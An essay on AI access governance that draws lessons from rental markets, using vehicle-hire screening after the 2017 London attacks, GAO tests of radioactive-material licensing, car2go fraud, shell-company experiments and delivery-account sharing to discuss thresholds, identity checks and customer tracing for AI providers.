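# Screening the Renter: What Rental Markets Teach About Controlling Access to Capable AI

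## Short-term access and what a check on it can do

Hiring a van for a day is much like opening an account with an AI provider. In both cases, the customer pays for temporary use of something that belongs to someone else, and the firm has usually never met them. The van firm can check a driving licence, ask what the van is for and fit a tracker. The AI provider can take payment details, sometimes ask for an identity document, and keep a record of what the customer sends. Nearly all of these customers are harmless, but a few could use a van that normally moves furniture to kill pedestrians, or use a model that can repair a company's software to break into it.

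An access check is any step that decides whether a customer may use something, how much of it, or on what terms. Firms that rent out trucks, aircraft, guns and industrial equipment have long had to design such checks while knowing little about their customers. AI companies now face a similar task. How much they can learn from rental firms depends on how closely access to an AI system resembles renting a machine.

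### Hire and sale

Hire, or rental, is paid, temporary use of something that someone else owns. The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* distinguishes it from a sale, in which the buyer pays to become the owner of the goods. In a hire, the customer gets possession of the goods and the right to use them for an agreed period on the contract's terms. (The Act separately defines hire-purchase, where the customer pays in instalments and can end up owning the goods.) Every hire contract includes an implied promise of "quiet possession", which broadly means that the customer can use the goods undisturbed until the hire ends, although the owner can still repossess them where the contract provides for it.

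Owners who rent out their property keep some control over it that sellers give up. A seller can refuse a buyer or attach a warning, but after the sale the buyer can do as they please. A vehicle rental firm can set conditions in the contract, track the vehicle while it is out, and take it back if the customer breaks the terms. If the firm learns something worrying about a customer on the second day of a week-long rental, it still has time to act.

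Thorough checks are hard for a rental firm to afford because it serves many strangers, wants to finish each transaction in minutes, and earns little from any one of them. Suppose a day's hire leaves a profit of £8, and a fuller background check takes a clerk twenty minutes at £15 an hour. The check costs £5, which is most of the profit on the hire but would be negligible on the sale of a £30,000 van. These figures are invented and margins vary, but firms are still pushed towards checks that take a minute and need no judgement from the clerk.

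In a hire with operator, the owner's own staff run the equipment, as when a crane comes with its driver or a chartered aircraft with its crew. The customer explains the job, and the operator does it or declines. This costs more, but someone who answers to the owner is present throughout the hire. In a self-drive hire, the owner learns what happened from a tracker, a complaint or the state of the van on its return.

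### What a check can achieve

A check can help a rental company refuse a customer, limit what the customer gets, notice misuse during the hire, or trace the customer afterwards. *The Rental Vehicle Security Scheme code of practice* (2026), from the UK's Department for Transport, sets out voluntary measures to stop rental vehicles from being used in terrorist attacks. Most of them help companies refuse or trace customers. Staff compare the photograph on the licence with the person at the counter, ask customers why they want a light commercial vehicle, and look up the operator's licence before renting out a large lorry. They also accept only electronic payment, record the card details and the driver number, and share rental data with the police on request where the law allows it.

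To help firms notice misuse, the department recommends training staff to spot and report suspicious behaviour and, depending on the firm's assessment of risk, fitting trackers. Limits on use are weaker, because a contract can cap the mileage or forbid certain uses but can't physically stop a driver from ignoring it.

The same measure can do badly at one of these jobs and well at another. The rule on electronic payment is nearly useless for refusing dangerous people, because most people who mean harm have a card. It is much better for tracing them, because a bank has usually tied the card to a name and an address. Even if the check fails to stop an attack, the police can use those details to look for the attacker or the people who helped.

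The value of a rental record depends on the crime. Someone who plans to steal a van or use hired vans repeatedly has reason to fear a record, but someone who expects to die in the attack does not. In that case, the record helps investigators and perhaps helps prevent a second attack.

### Knowing the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) means rules or practices for verifying who a customer is and, often, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The model comes from banking. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, lists four core duties for banks and some other financial firms. They must verify the customer's identity, verify the people behind a company, understand what the relationship is for, and keep monitoring it for suspicious transactions. KYC in this full sense therefore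 continues while the customer uses the service.

AI providers mostly do less. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the documentation of four large vendors and described their checks as account identity and request tracing, short of full regulatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks. For rented computing power, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a government-backed scheme that would apply only above a threshold of use. Egan and Heim accepted that it would miss some models in malicious hands, because a scheme covering everybody would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful.

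A clerk learns little about a corporate customer from its registered name. The beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define the term more narrowly for US banks. They count only individuals who directly or indirectly own 25% or more of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners, because at most four people can own a quarter each. Indirect stakes are added together. In FinCEN's example, Betty holds 20% of a company through one firm and 16⅔% through another, so her total of 36⅔% makes her a beneficial owner, although neither stake would qualify her alone.

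Under the same guidance, customers should name their ultimate owners, not "nominees" or "straw men". Rental firms face a simpler version of this trick, in which a straw renter passes the check and hands the access to another person. The licence is genuine and the face matches it, so the clerk won't detect the trick by examining either more closely. Tracing the rental leads only to the straw renter, who may not be willing to name the person who took the van.

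### What the customers of AI companies rent

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as a written question, into outputs, such as an answer. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Training and running a model both require AI chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), the best-known kind, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The data centres behind the most advanced models hold tens of thousands of these chips. Building such a data centre costs so much that AI developers often rent capacity instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

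Cloud compute is processing power that customers rent over the internet. It resembles self-drive car hire, because the customer decides what to run. The provider knows who is paying, which chips are busy and for how long. Heim and colleagues judge that the provider could probably also tell a very large training run from other work. But it cannot verify details, such as which data a customer is training on, without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider can close the account, and its records can help investigators connect a harmful system to a customer later.

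An API (application programming interface) here is a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The customer can use the model without having a copy of it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argued that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use, and that an API lets a developer offer the tool without handing over the information.

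Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the open-weight model, and the developer is no longer renting something out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall weights after release, and open-weight models have safeguards that are easier to remove and are harder to monitor than closed models. The report also put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. A customer rejected by an API provider may therefore have somewhere else to go, a problem known as displacement.

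AI agents complicate all of these arrangements. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, for instance to create files or act on websites, and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The person who passed the check can give an agent one instruction and leave, and the agent can send thousands of requests by the end of the day.

The four functions look quite different from one arrangement to the next:

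| | Self-drive van | Cloud compute | Model behind an API | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | At the counter | At sign-up, or later by closing the account | At sign-up, later, or one request at a time | Too late |
| Limit | Contract terms, which a driver can ignore | Number of chips and hours | Rate limits, blocked outputs, withdrawn features | Built-in safeguards, which users can remove |
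| Notice misuse | Trackers, alert staff | Amount and broad type of work | Each request and each answer | Little, if the model runs on the user's own machine |
| Trace | Licence, card and tracker records | Identity, billing and usage records | Account details and request logs | Little, unless the developer marked the weights |

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The law treats a hired van and an AI account differently. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* limits "goods" to tangible moveable items, so its definition of hire does not cover a model on a remote server. In practice, though, AI access resembles hire, especially hire with an operator. An API provider runs the model itself and can see each request, much as a crane driver sees each load, so it can do one job for a customer and decline the next. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who wants to prevent a language model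 from being used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data or, more simply, vet users and turn away those who want the model for that purpose.

In some ways the provider is better placed than the crane firm. It can cut a customer off remotely, and a repair to the model reaches every user at once, whereas the owner of a missing van has to find it first. Ansari counted twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of running models and found that the underlying technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But he considers these fifteen ready only where the provider cooperates and the user has low or moderate capability.

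The crane driver, though, can see the whole building site. An API provider handles far too many requests for staff to read them all, so software does most of the checking, and it may have only a fragment of the customer's project to check. A customer can request one piece of a program from the provider and do the rest at home or with a competitor. Reading requests also intrudes on the privacy of the harmless majority in a way that counting chip-hours does not.

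Tracing also has a time limit. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and offers opt-in arrangements that leave out the customer's content or retain no data. If the harm comes to light two months later, the account may still lead to a name, but the logs showing what that person asked for may be gone.

A rental firm has a limited number of vans, each in one place with one driver, whereas one person can use an AI model from almost anywhere through thousands of accounts at once. Security researchers call this use of many accounts a Sybil attack. Each account's use may look modest and ordinary, so per-account limits do little unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. Limits at one supplier likewise do little against a customer who uses several, unless the suppliers can connect that customer's activity. Ansari (2026), in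 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a customer refused by one cloud provider can spread the work over other providers or other countries. The paper adds that identity checks at a single firm are technically simple, but coordination between firms is hard.

The largest difference between renting out a van and renting out an AI model is what the customer keeps afterwards. A customer who returns a van no longer has it, but one whose AI account closes keeps whatever the model produced, whether that is a letter, a working program or a list of weaknesses in somebody's network. A cloud provider's customer may also keep the weights of a newly trained model. With enough paid requests, a customer can even make a partial copy of a rented model through distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Repossession is the remedy that a rental firm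 has and a seller lacks, but for an AI provider it only blocks future requests and doesn't recover what the model has already produced, so a provider that discovers misuse late is in the same position as a seller in that respect.

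## Deciding which hires need a check

A supplier that discovers misuse late can often do little about it, which is a good reason to check customers before the hire begins. But nobody can afford to check every customer thoroughly. UK residents rent cars about 10.9 million times a year and vans about 4.6 million times, according to *Vehicles as weapons* (2018), a threat assessment by the BVRLA, the British vehicle rental trade body. At the twenty minutes and £15 an hour assumed earlier, a fuller check for every van hire would take about 1.5 million hours a year and cost £23 million.

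Almost all of that time would go on harmless people. In 2017, attackers in London used rented vehicles three times, and two of those vehicles were vans. If clerks wrongly flagged one van customer in a thousand, they would raise 4,600 false alarms a year, and police would have to investigate them all to find the one or two customers planning an attack. The Chief Coroner of England and Wales' *Regulation 28 Report on Action to Prevent Future Deaths* (2019), which followed the inquests into the London Bridge attack, considers a similar problem at MI5, the UK's domestic security service. Victims' families wanted investigators to reconsider how much weight they gave to extremist material found on suspects' devices. The coroner declined to raise the matter as a concern, because "to prioritise everybody is to prioritise nobody".

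Suppliers and regulators therefore tend to apply quick checks to everyone and keep the slow ones for hires above a threshold of size, quantity or capability. A clerk can't measure how much harm a customer might do with a lorry, but can easily check its weight. British driving licences also use weight thresholds. People who passed their car test after 1996 can generally drive vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes, and need a further licence category for a 7.5-tonne lorry. Lawmakers set that limit for road safety, but it also keeps many people from hiring a larger lorry, whatever they want it for.

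A measurable threshold, such as vehicle weight, is quick to apply and treats customers alike, but weight is only part of what makes a vehicle dangerous. If the threshold is too high, it misses ordinary equipment that can kill, and if it is too low, staff spend their time checking people who are just moving furniture.

### The lorry the London Bridge attackers did not get

On the morning of 3 June 2017, Khuram Butt tried to book a 7.5-tonne lorry online. That night, he and two other men drove a hired van into pedestrians on London Bridge, then attacked people around Borough Market with knives. They killed eight people before police shot them dead.

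Accounts differ on why Butt didn't get the lorry. Within a week of the attack, police said that he had not entered payment details when prompted (CNN, 2017). The Irish Times' *Terrorist tried to hire lorry ahead of London Bridge attack* described a payment that did not go through. Euronews (2017) reported that it was unclear why he could not pay, or whether he had the right licence. Two years later, the inquest heard that the branch where he wanted to collect the lorry had closed at 11am that day, according to The Independent's *London Bridge attackers may have intended to target Oxford Street, inquest hears*. Both explanations could be true, since a customer who finds that he can't collect a lorry has no reason to pay for it. Neither explanation involves anyone at the rental firm recognising Butt as a danger and refusing him.

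Butt booked a Renault van from Hertz instead and had it that evening. The men loaded it with 29 bags of gravel to add weight, according to the BBC's *London Bridge inquests*. The van, which itself weighed about 2.5 tons, hit ten people, the Barking and Dagenham Post reported from the inquest. Two of them died, and the attackers stabbed six other people to death.

The failed booking probably reduced the harm. Gareth Patterson, a barrister for some of the victims, told the inquest that a bigger vehicle would have caused worse injuries to the survivors. The attack in Nice a year earlier, in which a man killed 86 people with a 19-tonne lorry, is a poor guide to what a 7.5-tonne lorry would have done on the pavement of a bridge, because he drove into a dense crowd. Losing the lorry didn't stop the London attack or postpone it to another day, and it didn't affect the attackers' use of knives.

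A strict check on lorries alone might well have pushed Butt towards a van, as the closed branch did. It would also have missed the other two attacks of 2017. In March, Khalid Masood drove a rented SUV into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge and killed four of them. In June, Darren Osborne killed one man with a rented van outside a mosque in Finsbury Park. The lightest of the three vehicles killed the most people. These attacks, like the one with a rented pickup truck in New Orleans in January 2025, show that a vehicle well below any lorry threshold can be deadly enough. Weight may still matter, since three attacks are far too few to rule it out and the coroner accepted that larger vehicles have a greater capacity to kill.

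The BVRLA has written a checklist for commercial vehicle firms to record why private customers want the vehicle, which in effect sets the threshold for a check at vans. Lowering the threshold to include cars would cover vehicles like Masood's, but another 10.9 million hires a year would need a check, and the extra answers might not help much. The BVRLA says that past attackers behaved like normal customers and aroused no suspicion, and that rental staff find it very hard to turn away somebody with the correct paperwork and a means of paying.

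The coroner asked the government and the industry to consider having rental firms report every hire in real time, whatever the vehicle, so that a computer could compare the names with the security services' list of people of interest. Butt was under investigation at the time, and the police officer leading the investigation told the inquest that he would have had the vehicle stopped if MI5 had told him of the hire. Because software would do the comparing, even the smallest car could be included, and officers would need to look only at the matches. But a senior MI5 witness doubted the idea's merits, given the likely cost and technical difficulty. It also wouldn't help with attackers who aren't on any list, which BVRLA says is most of them.

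### Weight limits for charter aircraft

US security rules for charter aircraft, which are mostly hired with an operator, use more than one weight threshold. Under part 1544 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, charter operators need a security programme for aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds (about 5.7 tonnes). The programme includes fingerprint-based criminal record checks on the flight crew. For private charters, where one customer hires the whole aircraft for invited passengers, a stricter programme applies above 45,500 kilograms and also requires operators to screen passengers and their hand luggage.

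The lower figure, 12,500 pounds, came from US aviation regulations, which already used it to define a "large" aircraft. It wasn't designed to measure what a hijacker could do. Reusing it is convenient because every operator already knows which aircraft exceed it, but it may suit its old purpose better than its new one.

The rules partly make up for this with other triggers. The stricter private charter programme also applies to any aircraft with 61 or more passenger seats, whatever its weight. It applies to smaller aircraft too if passengers board from, or get off into, the secure area of an airport terminal, because the danger then comes from where the passengers can go, not from the aircraft's weight. Vehicle rental firms would find this harder to copy, because a charter operator knows which airport it is flying to, while the driver of a hired van can go anywhere.

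### Small orders that add up

An attacker hiring a van can get under a threshold by choosing a smaller one. A customer buying a substance can also get under a threshold by splitting one large order into several small ones. The best evidence on splitting comes from covert tests of US controls on radioactive material, which industry uses to find flaws in metal welds and hospitals use to treat cancer.

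The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses possession of this material, although 39 states do most of the licensing within their own borders. Regulators sort quantities into five categories by how badly the material could injure someone who handled it. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times. If that smallest amount is one unit, two orders of six units each fall in category 3, but together they fall in category 2.

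Much stricter controls begin at category 2. A national system tracks each source in categories 1 and 2, and licence holders must report a sale by the end of the next business day. The system does not cover category 3, and the rules do not specifically require sellers to confirm with a regulator that a category 3 buyer's licence is genuine.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested these controls three times. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recounts how its investigators obtained a genuine licence through a shell company in 2007, altered it, and got sellers to commit to supplying a dangerous quantity of radioactive material, which a dirty bomb scatters using ordinary explosives.

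For the 2016 test, the investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for three licences. Regulators stopped two of the applications. In the third case, an official visited the site and found it empty, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The regulator approved the licence after the investigators promised to build the facilities and hire staff once they had it. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that they then altered the licence and secured commitments for several category 3 quantities, which added up to category 2. Duncan White, a health physicist at the NRC, acknowledged in a blog post that the two orders could have given the company double what its real licence allowed. He added that the larger quantity would have required extra security measures (White, 2016).

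In its most recent test, which began in 2020, GAO skipped the licence application and gave forged licences to five shell companies it had set up, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials* (2022). Two sellers accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 quantities. The investigators refused both deliveries on arrival, so the material went back to the sellers. The NRC noted in its response that a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent. GAO concluded that someone could obtain a category 2 quantity by buying from more than one seller.

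These tests are too small to show how often a criminal would succeed. Some checks did work, since two applications failed in 2016 and one order failed in the 2022 test. But better judgement by an individual seller would not have solved the splitting problem. A seller could check that its own order was below the threshold, but could not see what the customer had bought elsewhere.

GAO and the NRC also disagree about how much material counts as high-risk. In 2016, the NRC interpreted "high-risk" to mean categories 1 and 2, which fits a scale based on injury. The security experts GAO consulted also included some category 3 quantities. GAO says a dirty bomb with a single category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars in damage, mostly from clean-up costs and the loss of access to contaminated areas. A scale based on injury can easily understate that kind of harm.

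The regulator has responded slowly. The NRC carried out all three of GAO's 2007 recommendations, but GAO found in 2016 that it hadn't carried out one of them effectively. By July 2022, the NRC had implemented none of the 2016 recommendations, although it had begun work on a rule that would make sellers verify category 3 licences. After the latest test, it reminded licence holders of their existing duties. In March 2024, the commissioners announced that they could not decide on the draft rule, and GAO had recorded no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on making licences harder to forge, and expected to finish testing new security features in early 2027.

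All three tests involved purchases, but some firms hire out gauges that contain radioactive sources, for example to measure soil compaction on building sites. A customer who takes one away needs a licence to possess it, so the hire firm depends on much the same licence check as a seller. The NRC's reminders covered any transfer of radioactive material. A hire firm has one advantage over a seller, because it expects the gauge back and will notice if the customer keeps it.

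### What to count, and who keeps the total

To deal with splitting, somebody has to add the orders together. How much that achieves depends on which orders they can see:

| What counts towards the threshold | Who can keep the total | What still gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Each order separately | The clerk who takes the order | Several small orders, even at one firm |
| All of a customer's orders at one firm | The firm | Orders spread across firms |
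| A customer's orders at every firm | A regulator or a shared database | Orders under names that nobody has connected |

Counting by customer within one firm is easy because the firm already has the records. Counting across firms is harder because competitors must share customer information and someone must pay for the system. British rental firms already share some data through a BVRLA database, which held more than 8,000 people and companies in 2018, but it lists customers who have already caused trouble. A total across firms would also need to include customers with clean records, as the US tracking system does for the larger radioactive sources.

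The right total also depends on what the customer has to give back. Someone who hires ten vans one after another never has more than one at a time, so a firm worried about a convoy should count the vans that are out at the same time. But a customer who rents computing power can save the result of each session and continue from it in the next, perhaps with another provider. Ten small rentals can therefore do the work of one large rental, and a provider that counts only what the customer is using at any moment would miss this.

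How quickly the records are updated also matters. The US tracking system for radioactive sources can be updated the next business day because the sources move by road and somebody has to unload them. A daily total would be far too slow to keep up with an AI agent.

### Moving the line

London Bridge itself fell below a threshold for security advice. In 2017, specialist police advisers proactively offered advice to sites on a national priority list. To qualify, a site had to be crowded enough and have a sufficiently definite location. The bridge met neither criterion, even though a local police adviser and a private consultancy had each identified it that year as an attractive target. The Chief Coroner of England and Wales found the criteria too rigid and suggested that the government review them regularly.

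Local advisers could still choose to help sites that weren't on the list. Such discretion is useful alongside any threshold because it lets staff act on factors the measurement leaves out. It wasn't enough at London Bridge, where the adviser who had spotted the danger could consider only permanent barriers, which would have taken months or years to install. After the attack, the authorities put up temporary ones within two days.

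The exact criteria for the priority list are secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to pick a target just below the threshold but also harder for outsiders to notice if the threshold is wrong. The coroner's suggestions for reviewing it included outside consultants and test exercises. GAO ran exercises of this kind when it made covert purchases, and it found serious weaknesses each time. But GAO can only recommend changes, and the commissioners who had the power to change the threshold could not agree.

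Thresholds also become outdated as equipment changes. In 2025, the UK government began letting people with an ordinary car licence drive electric vehicles of up to 4.25 tonnes, because batteries make a van heavier without letting it carry more. A security check that began at 3.5 tonnes would now apply to some electric vans but not to diesel vans that do the same job. The computing thresholds in US AI policy have the opposite problem. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of them over time.

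## Establishing who the renter is

A rental firm has to recognise returning customers to add up their orders or to enforce a ban on somebody who has already caused trouble. It normally establishes identity in steps. Staff or software check whether the identity document is real, whether it belongs to the person presenting it and whether the payment card matches. If the customer is a company, somebody also has to find out who owns it. Each step checks something different, so the others don't make up for one that the firm skips.

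### The document and the face

A clerk looking at a driving licence, or software examining a photograph of one, can quickly and cheaply check whether it looks genuine. Veriff's *UK Right to Work checks are live* (2026), a press release from a company that sells identity checks, says an automated check takes under a minute and attributes delays to manual steps. But a good forgery also looks genuine, and sellers accepted GAO's forged licences for radioactive material. Asking the issuer whether it gave that licence to that person is a much stronger check, though it takes longer and the issuer has to be willing to answer.

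Even an issuer's confirmation shows only that the named person exists and holds a licence. The US Department of Justice's *Nineteen Brazilian Nationals Charged in Nationwide Conspiracy to Open Fraudulent Driver Accounts* describes prosecutors' allegations that a group used more than 2,000 stolen identities to open driver accounts with ride-hailing and delivery companies, then rented or sold the accounts to people who might not have qualified themselves. A background check adds little when the identity is stolen, because it examines the victim's record. In another case, according to trial evidence summarised by the Department, a Massachusetts man and his associates used other people's licences and social security numbers to pass checks of criminal records, sex offender registries and driving records.

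Comparing faces should catch this, because the thief's face won't match. Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, occasionally asks its riders for a selfie, which takes a few seconds, according to its page *Selfie checks to keep your account secure*. Riders can ask for a member of staff to judge the picture instead of software. But the check depends on the photograph used for comparison, which can be faked. A defendant in a third US case admitted paying people to alter licence photographs to show somebody else. He created hundreds of driver accounts and collected more than $375,000 in rent on them between June 2019 and January 2021, according to the US Department of Justice. If a customer supplies both the licence and the selfie, a match shows only that the same person appears in both. To learn more, the firm would need the issuer's own copy of the photograph.

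Someone can also swap the comparison photograph after sign-up. In London, a change to Uber's systems let unauthorised drivers upload their own photographs to other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers. This happened on at least 14,000 trips, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019), in which the city's transport regulator refused Uber a new licence. Uber's barrister later argued that only 24 drivers had exploited the flaw, Engadget reported, and the judge who heard the appeal sided with the company. If both figures are right, those drivers averaged nearly 600 trips each, so even a few people can misuse accounts many times if a firm doesn't recheck who is using them.

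### The payment card, and car2go's lost Mercedes

A payment card links the customer to someone a bank has usually identified, and checking it costs the rental firm almost nothing extra because the firm takes payment anyway. At a counter, a clerk can compare the name on the card with the name on the licence. Online, a customer who enters somebody else's card details may go undetected until the cardholder notices.

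Members of Car2go, a car-sharing service created by the carmaker Daimler, found a parked car with a phone app and drove it away without visiting a rental counter. For several years, staff had reviewed each new member's application by hand, which took a day or two. In April 2019, the company dropped these reviews to make joining faster, according to the Bloomberg Businessweek article *How A Rental App Lost Control Of Its Cars* (Brustein, 2019). Executives in Europe, where fraud was much rarer, had been keen on the change.

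Car2go says that on 13 April about 20 people opened some 80 accounts in Chicago with fake or stolen cards. Two days later, employees watched on a digital map as dozens of cars gathered on a few blocks in the west of the city. When the company sent workers to collect them, some of the thieves blocked the cars in and others made threats. The company could disable its cars remotely, but couldn't work out quickly enough which ones to disable. On 17 April it suspended its whole Chicago service because it could not tell honest customers from thieves (Chicago Sun-Times, 2019).

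*21 charged after dozens of Mercedes stolen from car-sharing service car2go* (Jacobo, 2019) reports that car2go first counted 100 missing cars, half of them Mercedes. The company later put the total at about 75 and recovered all of them, some without doors or seats. Trackers made the cars easy to find, but many of the drivers told police that they had innocently rented them from someone in the neighbourhood. Most of the 21 people charged faced only criminal trespass to a vehicle, and the one person charged with a felony was a 19-year-old carrying fake credit cards.

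The timing strongly suggests that the loosened checks led to the thefts, although Brustein notes that the thieves may have been probing the system all along. Car2go brought back manual reviews and reported no serious problems in the following two months, but that is a short period at one company, with no comparison city. The delay caused by manual review may have mattered as much as the reviewers' judgement, because a day or two gives a cardholder or bank time to spot a stolen card.

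ReachNow, BMW's rival service, launched in Brooklyn in 2016 with automated approval, and so many cars disappeared that paying members struggled to find one. It paused, switched to manual review and reopened, but the fraud continued, which was partly why it left Brooklyn in 2018.

### What a fake account costs

Many online services never ask for a document. They text a code to a phone number and treat the number as a sign that a real, separate person is signing up. A trade has grown up to supply these codes from "farms" of thousands of SIM cards, and its prices show how much of an obstacle the check is. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these prices for more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index. These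 were average prices for one code in the year to July 2025:

| Country, averaged over platforms | Price | Platform, averaged over countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

A thousand codes at these averages would cost $100 with British numbers and $4,930 with Japanese ones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. If they are right, a check by the phone company makes fake accounts more expensive on every platform that relies on phone numbers. But a comparison between countries can't easily separate the effect of the identity rules from the effect of the SIM price.

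Sellers' listed prices also don't account for codes that fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. A buyer who has to pay for failures pays the first seller almost five times the listed price for each working code. Much of the gap came from the type of number, since platforms have learned to block many of the cheap virtual ones. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals".

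Platforms can make codes more expensive by limiting how often they accept the same phone number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this with older prices for Google accounts, when a single-use code cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost up to 42 cents. At 42 cents, a SIM card is cheaper than buying codes only if it verifies at least four accounts, so a limit of three accounts per number removes the saving. Sellers still recover much of their cost by using the same SIM card to verify accounts on other platforms.

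These figures are all for phone codes. Passing a document check and a face check presumably costs a good deal more. The price matters far more to someone who needs thousands of accounts than to someone who needs one. For a single account, even the Japanese price is small compared with the value of a day's use of a Mercedes.

### Companies and their owners

In December 2009, officials searching a plane in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled that company. A shell company has no real business, but it can sign a hire contract and hold a bank account, so it can pass checks on its registration and means of payment while its beneficial owner stays hidden.

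In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer could get an anonymous shell company. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure the authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries around 2010 and 2011. They asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed.

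Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a government photo document), and 22% asked for no documents at all. Many firms never replied, so the researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an offer of an untraceable company. In the international sample, 8.4% of all emails produced such an offer, so the count was 12. A customer can send the same email to a dozen firms in an afternoon, so refusals cause little delay.

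The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, which let them measure whether firms treated risky customers differently. These are some of the results from the international sample, as shares of all emails sent:

| Customer described in the email | Emails | No reply | Asked for certified ID | Offered a company without ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk country | 1,118 | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
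| Government procurement, high-corruption country | 429 | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Links suggesting terrorist financing | 425 | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 381 | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| Mentions legal penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |

The customer who looked corrupt was about as likely as the low-risk one to be offered an anonymous company. The customer who looked like a terrorist financier was less likely to be offered one, but would still have needed to send only about 18 emails to get an offer. Findley and colleagues emphasise that firms were less likely to ask for certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra. But they were also less likely to offer a company without asking for any documents, so the extra money didn't clearly buy more anonymity.

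Some firms that didn't reply may have been politely refusing. To check, the researchers sent them a harmless question about whether they were still in business, and the vast majority ignored that too. The experiment also measured offers, not completed sales, so some firms might have asked for documents later.

Firms in wealthy countries did badly at checking identity. A customer looking for a firm that would skip the check would have had to approach more than 25 in offshore financial centres, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Of the US firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, but several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Telling a firm about the rule made it no more likely to comply, so supervision seems to matter more than knowing the rule.

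The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules, and found no visible improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported that offers without identification had risen from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while fully compliant replies had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The apparent decline may not be real, because refusals also rose and the two rounds used different pools of firms. The main reform of that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, but these registers did not require proof, and the British one included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

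A rental firm that looks up a corporate customer in such a register learns only what the customer chose to declare. To learn more, it has to ask for the owner's identity document and check the owner as it would any other renter, which takes much longer than searching the register.

### Who uses the account afterwards

A van customer shows a licence and drives off the same day, but a delivery platform account can stay open for years, and the person using it may not be the one who opened it. The BBC's *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers* reports that in June 2025 The Sun found legal riders in Britain renting out their Deliveroo and Just Eat accounts for as little as £40 a week. These riders are straw renters, so they would pass a stricter check at sign-up too.

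The platforms had made it easy to lend an account, because their contracts let a rider send a substitute. A UK government minister complained in a public letter that the substitutes could be people "completely unknown to your business". A boy called Leo began renting a Deliveroo account at 15, although the minimum age was 18. He was killed at 17 while riding a rented motorbike, according to Fortune (2024).

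Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats then began checking that account holders and registered substitutes had the right to work in Britain. Share Talk reported that Deliveroo told MPs it had removed 105 riders since April 2024 because their substitutes' documents were invalid. The UK government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working* says that the companies had acted against thousands of accounts by June 2025, but that illicit account sharing continued. The three companies agreed to check faces more often, and Just Eat went from monthly to daily checks.

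More frequent checks make lending an account more inconvenient. The lender has to help the borrower twelve times a year if selfies are monthly, but every working day if they are daily. A lender who lives with the borrower could still manage this. Deliveroo has since added checks on the rider's device, according to The Independent's *MP urges takeaway firms to give rider data to Government*.

It is hard to say how much account sharing the daily checks prevented. Personnel Today reports that real-time checks led the platforms to remove thousands of riders, but that count doesn't show how many rented accounts remain or how many removed riders found another account. A better test would compare the share of riders using somebody else's account before and after daily checks began, for instance through random street checks.

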